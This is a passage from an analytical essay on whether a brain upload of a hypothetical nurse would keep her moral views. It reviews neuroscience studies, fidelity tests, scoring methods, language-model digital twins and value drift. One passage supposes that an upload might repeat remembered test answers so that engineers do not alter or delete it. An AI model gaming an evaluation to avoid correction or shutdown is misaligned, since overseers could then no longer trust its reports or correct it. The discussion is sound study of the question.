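*Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on another neuromodulator, noradrenaline. There were 24 volunteers, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. Each volunteer took all three on different occasions, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew at the time which one it was.

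On citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, such as pushing someone. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Rejecting an offer punishes the other player, so both results fit a stronger reluctance to cause harm. The effects were larger in volunteers who scored high on a measure of empathy.

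Engineers copying Ruth would need to know how sensitive her own neurons are to serotonin. If they gave her upload an average person's response, a rise in serotonin that would make Ruth noticeably gentler might hardly affect the upload.

Several later findings support a link between serotonin and willingness to cause harm. The review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* reports that lowering people's serotonin through diet made them reject more offers in the ultimatum game, the opposite of citalopram's effect. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) studied decisions about real pain rather than imaginary victims. They had already found that most people are more reluctant to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. In the new trial, which the University of Oxford's *EP researchers find that serotonin and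 dopamine drugs affect decisions to harm* describes as randomised and double-blind, citalopram made people more averse to causing harm, while levodopa, which raises dopamine, made them less altruistic.

*Normal Human Variation*, a philosophical paper on human enhancement, warns against reading too much into the 2010 dilemmas, which were hypothetical and had no agreed answers. It is also uncertain whether the drug raised or lowered serotonin. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* notes that a single dose of a drug like citalopram can lower serotonin in some areas. A genetic difference in the serotonin system seems to matter little by itself. Earlier studies had given inconsistent results, but *The long and the short of it*, by Armbruster, Lesch and Strobel, tested 157 healthy adults and found that one such variant had no overall effect on *U*, *D* or the usual moral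 score.

Together, these studies make it likely that serotonin influences how much people mind causing harm, but they do not establish how large the influence is. Ruth's serotonin must have varied over the years without changing her opinion of doctors who deceive patients, so a modest error in its level would be more likely to affect her most finely balanced decisions than her settled views.

Lorazepam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, appears to affect moral choices but not moral judgements. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* reports two experiments, with 41 and 31 participants, in which the drug influenced what people chose but not whether they thought the harm permissible. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (2025) also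 found no significant change in judgement. If this difference between choice and judgement is real, an upload with faulty neural inhibition might do something it sincerely condemns.

### Magnetic stimulation and the judgement of intent

Ruth sympathises with a nurse who gives the wrong drug by accident, but she would want a nurse arrested for trying to poison a patient, even if the attempt failed. To tell these cases apart, she has to work out what each nurse believed and intended. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is very active when people do this.

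*Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Young et al., 2010) tested whether this brain region contributes to moral judgement. A magnetic coil held against the scalp produces weak currents that briefly stop nearby neurons from firing normally. In the first experiment, volunteers received stimulation for 25 minutes and then rated actions from one (absolutely forbidden) to seven (absolutely permissible), according to MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*. In the second, they received half-second bursts at the moment of judgement. Both experiments were small, with eight volunteers in the first and twelve in the second, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*.

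In one story, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed. Volunteers rated failed attempts like this as more permissible when the region was disrupted than after stimulation of a nearby region. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that the stimulation biases people's judgements without completely reversing them.

Later experiments also found that the region affects moral judgement, but they differ on which judgements it affects. In *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments*, a weak electric current that made the region more excitable led people to blame others less for accidents but did not change how they judged failed attempts. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, ran current through both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement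 Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, they found that damping the right side while exciting the left reduced blame for failed attempts, much as the magnetic pulses had. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, suggest that the region may do more than one job and that different methods may reveal different ones.

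Inconsistent results can also mean that some of the effects are not real. *The Use and Abuse of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* surveyed researchers who stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement, and found that only 45 to 60 per cent had reproduced published effects with some success. Some admitted to questionable research practices they had not reported. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* raises similar concerns about studies that stimulate the brain with electric current, including small samples and a tendency to publish only positive results.

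A more recent experiment with 66 adults offers somewhat firmer support. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* combined magnetic pulses with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Within about 65 milliseconds, a pulse to the right temporoparietal junction produced a stronger response at the front of the brain when people viewed deliberate harm than when they viewed accidental harm. People with stronger responses judged the deliberate harm more harshly. Pulses to two other regions had no such effect.

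A copy of Ruth would therefore need an accurate model of this region and its connections to the front of the brain. If the model were poor, the upload might excuse the nurse who tried to poison her patient, because the patient lived. It could do so while caring about patients as much as Ruth does, because the mistake would be about what the nurse was thinking.

### Hormones

The evidence is mixed on whether testosterone and cortisol affect moral judgement. An effect would be plausible because, as Mandelbaum observed, levels of these hormones help to predict aggression.

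Cortisol rises under stress, and several studies had reported that stressed people more often refuse to kill some people to save others. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, reanalysed the data from one earlier study, then ran a new study with methods registered in advance. They found no detectable effect in either. They examined long-lasting stress, so sudden stress might still have an effect, and stress is only a rough indicator of hormone levels.

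Some early studies linked high testosterone levels to utilitarian answers. In 2019 the psychologist Skylar Brannon and her colleagues gave people testosterone or a placebo and expected to find the same link, but the people who received testosterone instead became more sensitive to moral rules.

Engineers can learn little from these findings about what a missing hormone would do to an upload's principles. Settled views seem fairly robust to hormonal change in ordinary life. A woman of Ruth's age has usually been through the menopause, and few people expect it to change her mind about honesty, though it may affect her patience.

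### Feelings from the body

Hormones are one way the body affects the brain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the 2007 study of prefrontal patients, thinks that signals from the heart, gut and skin also help people decide. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when an action turns out badly, the person feels it in her body, and the prefrontal cortex learns to associate that feeling with the kind of situation that caused it. When she next considers something similar, the feeling or a trace of it returns and steers her away before she has reasoned it through.

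The main evidence comes from a card game. Some decks pay large rewards but lose money in the long run, while others pay small rewards and come out ahead. After some practice, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they choose from a bad deck, and they learn to avoid it. Patients with prefrontal damage do not sweat in advance, and they go on choosing the bad decks. The two young adults injured in infancy behaved the same way. Their bodies could still react, since they sweated normally at a sudden loud noise, but they did not react to a risk they were only considering.

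Similarly, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses to a moral dilemma are less willing to endorse the harm it involves. Patients with prefrontal damage endorse the harm without first having this skin response.

This evidence does not prove that the feeling guides the decision. The prefrontal cortex might produce the decision and the sweating separately, in which case a copy would not need the sweating. In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned people carefully during the card game and found that players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so they might have been acting on that knowledge rather than on a bodily signal.

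People with spinal cord injuries provide a more direct test, because a break high in the cord cuts off much of the feeling from the body. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with such injuries, and many said their anger and fear had weakened, especially those with higher breaks. Later studies found people with similar injuries who reported emotions as strong as before. In 2001 Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the card game to patients with damage high in the cord, and they played as well as uninjured people.

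The somatic marker hypothesis is compatible with that result, because bodily signals can reach the brain without passing through the spinal cord. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut, and hormones arrive in the blood. Damasio also allows for an "as-if" loop, in which the brain imitates the signals a bodily reaction would have sent. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, but it helps anyone building an upload, because if Ruth's brain can imitate her body's reactions, an accurate emulation of her brain will be able to as well.

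Brain chemistry and bodily feeling also affect each other. In *A single oral dose of citalopram increases interoceptive insight in healthy volunteers* (2022), 47 people judged whether tones were in time with their own heartbeat and said how confident they were. When they had taken citalopram, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The experiment did not involve moral judgement, but it shows why engineers could not safely adjust serotonin and bodily feedback as though they were independent.

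### Whether a mind without a human body would have other concerns

The most sweeping claim about the body comes from a participant in an online discussion of uploading, who argued that a digital mind would not share human values even if it began as a perfect copy of a brain. The participant reasoned that humans need comfort and die easily, so love is useful to them because it motivates others to look after them. A mind that neither died nor had children would have less use for love, and might care more about moving to a better body. The participant added that a person on a permanent drip of cocaine would have different values despite having the same brain.

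Another participant replied that lifelong quadriplegics can love. If engineers replaced a quadriplegic's brain with a perfect emulation and gave it similar inputs and outputs, it should go on loving. Cocaine changes a person's values by changing how the brain works, so the example supports the view that values depend on the brain. An engine thrown into the sea stops delivering its usual power, but that doesn't show that the power came from somewhere else.

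The reply is right about cocaine. Long-term drinking is a real case of the same kind. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) gave 50 dilemmas to 20 people dependent on alcohol and 20 healthy people. The dependent group gave more utilitarian answers. The comparison cannot show whether drinking changed their judgement or whether people who judged that way were more likely to drink. If drinking did change their judgement, it probably did so through the brain, since alcohol dependence impairs functions of the prefrontal cortex.

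The quadriplegic example shows only that people can love without moving or feeling most of their bodies. But a quadriplegic still has a heartbeat, hormones and hunger, can fall ill and die, and usually depends on others more than most people do. A mind with no body would lack all of these, and no human has ever lived that way.

The objector confuses why human beings came to love with why Ruth loves her daughter. Caring for one another helped people's ancestors survive, but Ruth does not love her daughter to get something back. She would not stop if she learned that she would never need anyone's help again. An upload that copied her attachment would start out loving her daughter, whether or not love was still useful. The objector may have a point, though, about whether that love would last through a century without illness or old age.

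### What a simulated body would have to supply

Ruth's upload would need a body that does more than move and see. When Ruth realises that she has given a patient the wrong dose, her brain sends signals that speed up her heart and tighten her stomach. Her brain then senses those changes, which may increase her alarm and keep her attention on the mistake. A simulated body would need to receive the same signals, change as her body would, and send signals back at the right time. A recording of a heartbeat would not be enough, because it would not speed up when she noticed her error.

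The body's slower systems matter too, so it would have to produce stress hormones over minutes and hours, and tiredness over a day. It would also have to run at the same speed as the model. If an upload ran much faster than a brain, a robot body could seem to it to take many minutes to blush, so it would need a simulated body instead.

Leaving out pain, hunger and fatigue could change an upload's morals, though designers would be tempted to do it and few people would object. Ruth stays after her shift with dying patients although her back hurts and she wants to go home. An upload of her that never tired could stay without giving anything up, and might eventually find it hard to understand why other nurses leave. It would still need some way to understand tiredness, because much of Ruth's sympathy for patients depends on knowing what their bodies feel like.

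Ruth's habits also depend on her surroundings, which a body alone cannot supply. A call bell or a relative crying in the corridor prompts her to act, and an upload in an empty virtual office would hear neither.

### What a preserved brain could and could not reveal

A scan of a preserved brain captures one moment, so it is best suited to recording things that last. Connections between neurons last, and many neuroscientists who answered a survey on memory and brain preservation thought that memories are stored mainly in lasting structures of this kind. Ruth's serotonin level on the day she died is much less important, since it would have been different a week earlier. An emulation needs the machinery that controlled the level, including the cells that release serotonin, the molecules that remove it and the receptors that respond to it.

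Much of that machinery consists of molecules that electron microscopes barely show. Chemical labels can mark some kinds of receptor, but labelling every important kind throughout a human brain would be a far larger task than mapping the wiring. Engineers would have to estimate whatever they could not measure, for example from averages of other brains, which is called gap-filling. They could make some of these estimates more reliable by testing Ruth before she died, measuring her hormones from blood samples and recording how her heart responds to bad news.

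The table lists the main things moral judgement seems to depend on. The right-hand column is a forecast from studies of living people, since nobody has observed any of these losses in an upload.

| What judgement depends on | Could a scan of a preserved brain record it? | Likely effect of losing or distorting it |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between neurons | Yes in principle, because electron microscopy shows single synapses, though software and people make errors in tracing them | Varies with the place. Prefrontal errors could weaken guilt and change verdicts on hard dilemmas, as in the patients of Koenigs and colleagues. Errors near the right temporoparietal junction could make intentions count for less |
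| Receptor densities | Only partly, and only with chemical labelling as well as electron microscopy | Neurons would respond too strongly or too weakly to the same chemical, which could change temperament and moral feeling. The size of the effect is unknown |
| Neuromodulator levels | No, except perhaps for a single moment. Labelling could help to identify the cells that release them | A modest change in reluctance to cause harm, larger in some people than in others |
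| Hormones | No, because most of the glands lie outside the brain. Blood tests during life could help | Changes in patience and aggression are plausible. Effects on moral verdicts remain uncertain |
| Bodily feedback | No. The brain contains the pathways that receive the signals but not the organs that send them | Possibly weaker fear and anger, and less hesitation before doing harm. Evidence from spinal cord injuries suggests that people can tolerate a partial loss |
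| Surroundings | No, apart from the person's memories of them | Verdicts and principles could remain while habits of care had no occasion to appear |

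## Incomplete copies, and how to test whether moral views survived

The first human uploads would almost certainly contain some guesswork. A simulated neuron needs a number for every term in its equations, so engineers would have to guess any values that the scan missed.

### How engineers would fill the gaps

The simplest way to fill a gap in the scan is to use an average from other brains. If engineers cannot count a particular serotonin receptor in Ruth's cells, they can use the typical density for cells of that type. This would make the upload more like an ordinary person wherever data was missing, so Ruth's unusual traits would be most at risk. For example, she reports mistakes that nobody else would have found, which few nurses do. If she does so partly because she is unusually sensitive to serotonin, an average value would weaken the habit. The same procedure might make the upload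 of a selfish man slightly kinder than he was.

Engineers can make better guesses from what the scan does reveal. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest starting with small animals such as roundworms and young zebrafish, because researchers can map an animal's neurons and record them firing. Engineers would train a machine-learning model to predict a synapse's electrical behaviour from its size, or a neuron's from its shape, and then apply the model to a scan of a larger brain. Holler and colleagues gave this plan some support in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

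However, engineers would need to know other properties besides strength. An online essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, points out that neurons also change their shape and gene activity over minutes, hours and days. The rules behind those changes would be harder to infer from a still image.

Engineers could set the remaining numbers by training. They would start with rough numbers, then repeatedly run the emulation, compare its behaviour with a target and adjust the numbers to reduce the difference. Researchers have done something similar with models of the fruit fly brain. Lappalainen and colleagues trained one in 2024 to perform a task, and Cowley and colleagues trained another to match the fly's behaviour. For Ruth, the target might be recordings of her brain, her past choices, or general competence, such as speaking fluently and learning the routines of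 a new ward.

### Why a copy might match at first and diverge later

Training makes an emulation behave correctly in the situations engineers train it on, and many different sets of numbers might do that equally well. The essay argues that few of them would make the emulation human, because it is easier to find some mechanism that works than the one people actually have, and easier to reward an emulation for being useful than for being like a person. The result would combine parts copied from a human brain with trained parts that work differently. The essay describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes more alien because it learns from experience in a way that no human does.

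A small error in a learning rule could have this effect. Suppose Ruth associates cutting corners with guilt, and the association keeps 99.9 per cent of its strength from one day to the next if nothing reinforces it. The engineers cannot see this rate in the scan. They train the emulation on conversations lasting a few minutes and arrive at 99 per cent instead. After a day, the two associations differ in strength by less than one percentage point, which no interview would detect. After a year without reinforcement, the remaining strengths are:

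Ruth: 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69  Upload: 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.03

Ruth would still feel most of the guilt, but the upload would feel almost none, even though no argument or event had changed its mind about its principles.

Engineers might try to avoid the problem by modelling only the brain's fast electrical signals and leaving out the slow changes that support learning. The essay's author thinks such an emulation might be accurate for a second or half a minute, but not for ten minutes. It might give Ruth's verdict on a surgeon who hid a diagnosis, but it could not listen to his explanation, think about it overnight and decide she had been unfair.

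The argument is most convincing when engineers train the emulation for general competence. Training on Ruth's own recordings and choices makes it more like her, and her wiring rules out many of the alternatives. The author replies that imitation, too, is easier to get roughly right than to get right in the human way, and cites language models as evidence. But language models don't start with human wiring, so they are weak evidence of how far a mostly copied brain would stray.

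The author, who admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience, argues that the more of an emulation engineers fill in with machine learning, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values. This is hard to dispute. The essay also makes the broader claim that partial emulations would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

### How much lost detail a brain can tolerate

The guesses might not matter much if moral character can survive losing a lot of detail. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients who recover well wake with their memories and character. An emulation therefore probably does not need to reproduce the exact pattern of firing at the moment of the scan. Even the essay accepts that nobody would have to simulate every protein and fat molecule in every cell.

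Brains also tolerate some errors much better than others. Imagine a neuron that adds up signals from 10,000 synapses of equal strength. If engineers get each strength wrong by about 30 per cent, with the errors independent and as likely to be too high as too low, most of the errors cancel. The typical error in the total is:

30% ÷ √10,000 = 0.3%

If they instead make every synapse 5 per cent too strong, the total is 5 per cent too high, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel. The smaller error therefore does more damage.

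Gap-filling tends to produce errors of this kind. A wrong average for a serotonin receptor would affect every cell that uses it, and a wrong learning rule would affect everything the upload learned. Scanning errors may be more scattered, but they can still add up. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite a map of a fruit fly larva's brain in which manual checks suggested that some connections were missing. They warn that such omissions in a human upload could erase or distort memories.

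Animal experiments could show which details of a brain an emulation must copy. One reader of the online essay argued that a sensible project would emulate fruit flies first, then mice, then perhaps small primates, so researchers would learn whether a particular kind of molecule was important long before they emulated a person. This would work well for movement and memory, but less well for morals. Rats sometimes free trapped companions, so researchers could crudely test an emulated rat's concern for others, but that wouldn't show whether a human emulation had kept the person's views on lying to someone who is dying.

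### Deciding how much fidelity is enough

Scientists disagree on what would make an emulation "good enough", according to an article from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research. The article quotes a warning that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them.

Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, which is concerned with uploading, propose deciding the matter with tests. They expect engineers to balance fidelity against the computing power and memory required. For example, a simulation advances in small time steps. Halving the step typically doubles the computing needed, but too long a step can artificially synchronise neurons' firing. Storing a number for each synapse in 8 bits rather than 64 saves much memory but may also change how the network behaves. Engineers could run the same emulation with different settings,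 give each version the same tests, and choose the most faithful one their computing resources allow.

Some of the tests would measure the network, including how often neurons fire, how closely they synchronise and how they respond to a stimulus. Others would measure what the upload can do, with mazes, memory tasks, vocabulary questions, planning puzzles and questions about the person's own past. The upload should match the original's scores rather than beat them. If the original had dyslexia, Linssen and Koene would expect the upload to have it too.

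Their examples include tests of social understanding and helpful behaviour, but not of moral judgement. A moral test would detect cost-cutting that damages a person's character but leaves their intelligence intact. Most of the adults with prefrontal injuries, for example, would probably have done well on a vocabulary test. If a company compared two versions of Ruth's upload only on memory and language, it might choose the cheaper one without learning that this version was also less compassionate. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality at different prices, so people with less money might get emulations that preserve less of their conscience.

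Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload. Leaving a biological body could reasonably change someone's personality, needs and goals, and later results would reflect both those changes and errors in the copy. But an upload with a faulty learning rule would get worse over time, so the first tests could miss the fault. Engineers would need to test it immediately, then again after some hours and some weeks, with tasks that required it to learn something new.

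If the upload's moral views had shifted by then, its other abilities might help explain why. If it had become less troubled by its mistakes and was also forgetting street names unusually fast, the engineers would have good reason to suspect its learning rule. If its memory were normal, it might instead have changed its mind about how much blame a tired nurse deserves.

### How often people agree with their own verdicts

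Any moral test has to allow for people answering the same question differently at different times. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 adults six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Six to eight days later, the participants answered the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed so that they would be less likely to remember the stories. They answered on a scale from one (the character should definitely do it) to seven (definitely should not).

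On average, 49 per cent of the answers changed, by about two points on the scale. Many of these changes were only in strength of opinion, but 14 per cent of answers crossed the midpoint, from approving of the sacrifice to opposing it, or the reverse. The proportion that crossed ranged from 8 per cent for a dilemma about a transplant to 20 per cent for one about gas. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

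Most of the reversals seem to have been wavering rather than reconsideration, though some may have been careless answers. The researchers tested whether people had changed their verdicts for good reasons by inviting everyone back for a third round, which 241 people completed satisfactorily. A verdict changed for a good reason should usually have lasted, but people who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

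Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with earlier studies of moral questionnaires and found little sign that people are more consistent about ordinary moral questions than about sacrificial dilemmas, which are difficult by design. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) also found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were about as stable as answers to dilemmas. Ruth's opinion of deceitful surgeons could still be more stable than these results suggest, because averages can hide a few views that someone never changes.

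People look more consistent when researchers add up many verdicts. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults twice and found a correlation of 0.66 between their average answers in the two sessions. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers didn't help predict the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's overall correlation was also 0.66. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgements from each person in eight contexts known to affect such answers. The contexts did affect the answers, but people who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be so in the rest, and their combined scores were almost perfectly consistent.

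Although a combined score reliably measures a person, it is an unreliable way to check a copy, because two people can be equally willing to sacrifice one life to save several while disagreeing about which lives to sacrifice. The test of an upload therefore needs to compare individual verdicts as well as combined scores.

Studies of kidney allocation suggest how to collect those verdicts. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and faced the same choices ten times over two weeks. The researchers varied the order of the patients and the facts about them, so that a participant who always picked the first patient would not count as consistent.

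*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study, with 1,410 participants and five sessions. The researchers presented six of the choices twice in every session, which helps distinguish wavering from a lasting change. If Ruth gives different answers to the same question an hour apart, she is probably undecided, but if she gives one answer throughout the first session and the opposite answer throughout the last, she has probably changed her mind.

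Asking people to explain themselves can also change their verdicts. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Others wanted more information than the cases provided, and might have filled in the missing facts differently on another day. Testers should therefore describe each case fully and collect all of Ruth's verdicts before asking her to defend any of them, and do the same with the upload.

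### Scoring the copy

Suppose Ruth judges 200 cases a few weeks before her scan and judges them again a week later. She gives the same verdict on 170 of them (85 per cent). The scan destroys her brain, and her upload then judges the same cases. It matches her first verdicts on 153 (76.5 per cent).

It would be unfair to expect the upload to agree with Ruth more often than she agrees with herself. The natural correction is normalised agreement, which divides the copy's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with herself:

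normalised agreement = 0.765 ÷ 0.85 = 0.90

The engineers have to measure the denominator of this fraction by testing Ruth twice while she is still alive. If they tested her only once, they could not tell whether the upload's 47 disagreements were errors in the copy or cases on which she had always wavered.

A score of 0.90 sounds like nine-tenths of a moral outlook, but it may be much less. Most people agree about many moral questions, so a stranger would also match many of Ruth's answers. Suppose another nurse at her hospital matches 145 of the 200, for a normalised agreement of 0.85. The upload has matched only eight more verdicts than a colleague who has never met her, whereas Ruth matched 25 more. On that comparison, the upload has captured about a third of what distinguishes Ruth's verdicts from her colleague's:

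(153 − 145) ÷ (170 − 145) = 0.32

This comparison is especially important when engineers have filled an upload's gaps with averages, because those averages would make it resemble the colleague. The most informative cases are those on which Ruth's verdict is settled and unusual. Her opinion that a nurse should report a harmless error nobody will find would be a much better test than her opinion that poisoning patients is wrong.

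Averages can also hide the loss of an entire concern. Suppose a second upload initially matches Ruth on 170 of the 200 cases, as often as she matches herself, including all ten that ask whether to help strangers at some cost. An error in the copy then removes its concern for strangers, and it gets all ten wrong. Its raw agreement falls only from 85 to 80 per cent, and its normalised agreement is 0.94. That is higher than the first upload's score, even though the first upload's errors might all have been on close calls.

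Scoring each subject separately would reveal the problem, since a copy that usually agreed with Ruth would almost never fail all ten cases by chance. Ten cases are too few to detect partial damage, though. If an undamaged copy had an 85 per cent chance of matching Ruth on each case, it would still miss three or more of the ten about 18 per cent of the time. Testers would need many more cases about strangers, and about every other subject they wanted to check.

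A perfect score has its own problem, because a copy that never wavers can score higher than one that wavers exactly as Ruth does. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth says yes to a particular case. If she judges it on two independent occasions, the probability that her answers agree is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

When *p* is 0.9, this comes to 0.82. A faithful copy with the same *p* would also agree with Ruth 82 per cent of the time, so its normalised agreement would be 1. A rigid copy that always said yes would agree with her 90 per cent of the time and score about 1.10. Choosing the copy with the highest score would therefore favour the rigid one, even though it had lost Ruth's capacity for doubt.

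Testers could catch this by asking the upload the same question repeatedly, as the kidney researchers did with people. They could also vary the order of the cases and restore the upload to a saved state before each question, so that it would not remember its earlier answers. They could then estimate its *p* for each case much more precisely than they could have estimated Ruth's.

### Why verdicts do not establish conduct

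Even a well-designed questionnaire measures only what an upload says. An upload could make every moral judgment Ruth ever made and still behave differently from her, like the adults with prefrontal injuries, who could often explain the right thing to do but failed to do it.

An upload may also have a reason to give the expected answer. Linssen and Koene note that people taking psychological tests sometimes present themselves as better or worse than they are. Ruth's upload would remember the test she took before the scan, and might believe that the engineers would alter or delete it if it failed. It could then repeat the answers it remembered Ruth giving, even if its own views had changed.

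A test of conduct would have to give the upload something to lose. Engineers could place it on a simulated ward, let it give a patient the wrong dose, and see whether it reported the mistake when it believed nobody else knew. They would need to have tested Ruth the same way. Hospital records would not be enough, because they include the errors she reported but not any she successfully hid.

One trial would prove little. Suppose Ruth reports 95 per cent of such errors and her upload reports 80 per cent. Both would probably report the first one. Over 20 trials, the upload would have only about a 7 per cent chance of reporting 19 or more, so the difference would probably be apparent. Ruth would become suspicious long before her twentieth hidden test, but the upload would not if the engineers restored it to the same saved state before each test, because it would not remember the earlier ones.

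The procedure would be deceptive and distressing, especially for someone who hates deception as much as Ruth does. If the upload is conscious, it would repeatedly believe that it had endangered a patient. Ruth could agree to the tests before her scan, but it is doubtful whether she could consent on behalf of the upload.

### Imitations built from words

Nobody can yet give such a test to a human upload, but researchers have tested software that imitates particular people from their words. In 2012, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt described her proposal for an early version, the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment. Volunteers would build a digital record of their lives, and software would use it to reproduce their personalities. Psychologists would assess each person from the record, interview the software, and compare the two. Rothblatt intended the experiment to last for decades and acknowledged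 that it needed clearer criteria for success.

Language models made it possible to test many people at once. In 2024 Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues had an AI program interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. The model's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, matched about 69 per cent of people's own. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their earlier answers, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

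Imitations given only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 0.71. Much of the 0.85 therefore came from general facts of this kind. The interviews closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect score. In games where players decided how much money to keep or share, the interview-based imitations scored 0.66 on a related measure based on correlation. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.85, but the games come closer to testing moral conduct than the survey does.

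In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University released answers from more than 2,000 people to some 500 questions, so that researchers could build imitations of those people, called "digital twins". The team's twins matched about 72 per cent of people's answers to a set of repeated questions. When the people answered those questions again, they matched about 82 per cent of their own earlier answers. The ratio of the two rates, or normalised agreement, was about 0.88.

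A larger project later that year, involving some of the same researchers, was less encouraging. It compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies, and the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. A twin can match many of a person's answers by giving the most common ones, but predicting how that person will differ from everyone else requires information about what is unusual about them.

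All these averages combine moral questions with many others, so none of them measures moral views alone. The language models are also older than today's best, and newer imitations may do better.

The results cannot show how well a copy of a brain would do, because a brain copy would go wrong in different ways from a twin. A twin learns from what a person has said and gives typical opinions on anything the record doesn't cover. A brain copy could share Ruth's opinion of a case without having been told it, but it could have the wrong sensitivity to serotonin.

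Digital twins built from a two-hour conversation, without copying any of a person's neurons, reached a normalised agreement of 0.85, so a similar score would be poor evidence that an upload worked as Ruth's brain did. Engineers could interview Ruth before her scan, build a twin from the transcript, and give it the same 200 cases. If her upload scored no higher than the twin, the upload's verdicts would be no evidence that the scan had captured more of her moral outlook than the interview had.

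## How an upload's values could change after it starts running

Suppose the engineers make no mistakes, so Ruth's upload starts with her whole moral outlook and learns from experience exactly as her brain would have. Its values can still change, because Ruth's own values would change if she had to live as the upload does. How much they change depends on how strange that life is and how long it lasts.

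### A faster life among slower people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts an economy in which uploads do most of the work. He expects them typically to run at 1,000 times human speed, the figure that Bostrom and Yudkowsky also used. At that speed, an upload experiences about 2.7 years in one calendar day and a century in a little over five weeks.

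To an upload running at this speed, other people would seem almost motionless. Ruth's daughter calls on Sundays, but the upload would experience 19 years between calls, and a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours. The upload could slow down to human speed to talk, but its fast colleagues would live through six weeks during an hour's call.

It would probably spend most of its time with other fast uploads. Hanson calculates that uploads at this speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. He also expects uploads to cluster at certain speeds and form social classes, with the fastest at the top. A small community that rarely hears from outsiders could develop its own opinions about what is decent. People keep some of their moral habits because others notice when they lapse, but Ruth's daughter might not notice a lapse for 19 years.

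Not every upload would run this fast. Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that great speed is not worth its cost while most co-workers and machines still run at human pace. An upload nursing biological patients would have to keep to their speed, so it would take a hundred calendar years to gain a hundred years of experience.

Power would also be new to Ruth, who has always answered to doctors, patients and managers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* attributes the potential power of uploads to speed and copying, which together could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Nobody, including Ruth, has seen how she would treat people who could neither check her work nor stop her. A perfect copy would inherit that disposition, and its friends might be surprised by it. However, most of the uploads in Hanson's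 forecast have very little power. They earn barely enough to rent their hardware and work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

An upload's mind might age even if its body does not. In 1994 Hanson speculated that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or become less and less able to learn. In *The Age of Em* he expects them to grow inflexible within a few centuries of subjective time, and to retire because younger minds do the work better. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through three centuries in less than four months. An inflexible mind might hold its values more firmly than a flexible one, but understand less and less of the world it applied them to. This is guesswork, since no human has lived much beyond 120.

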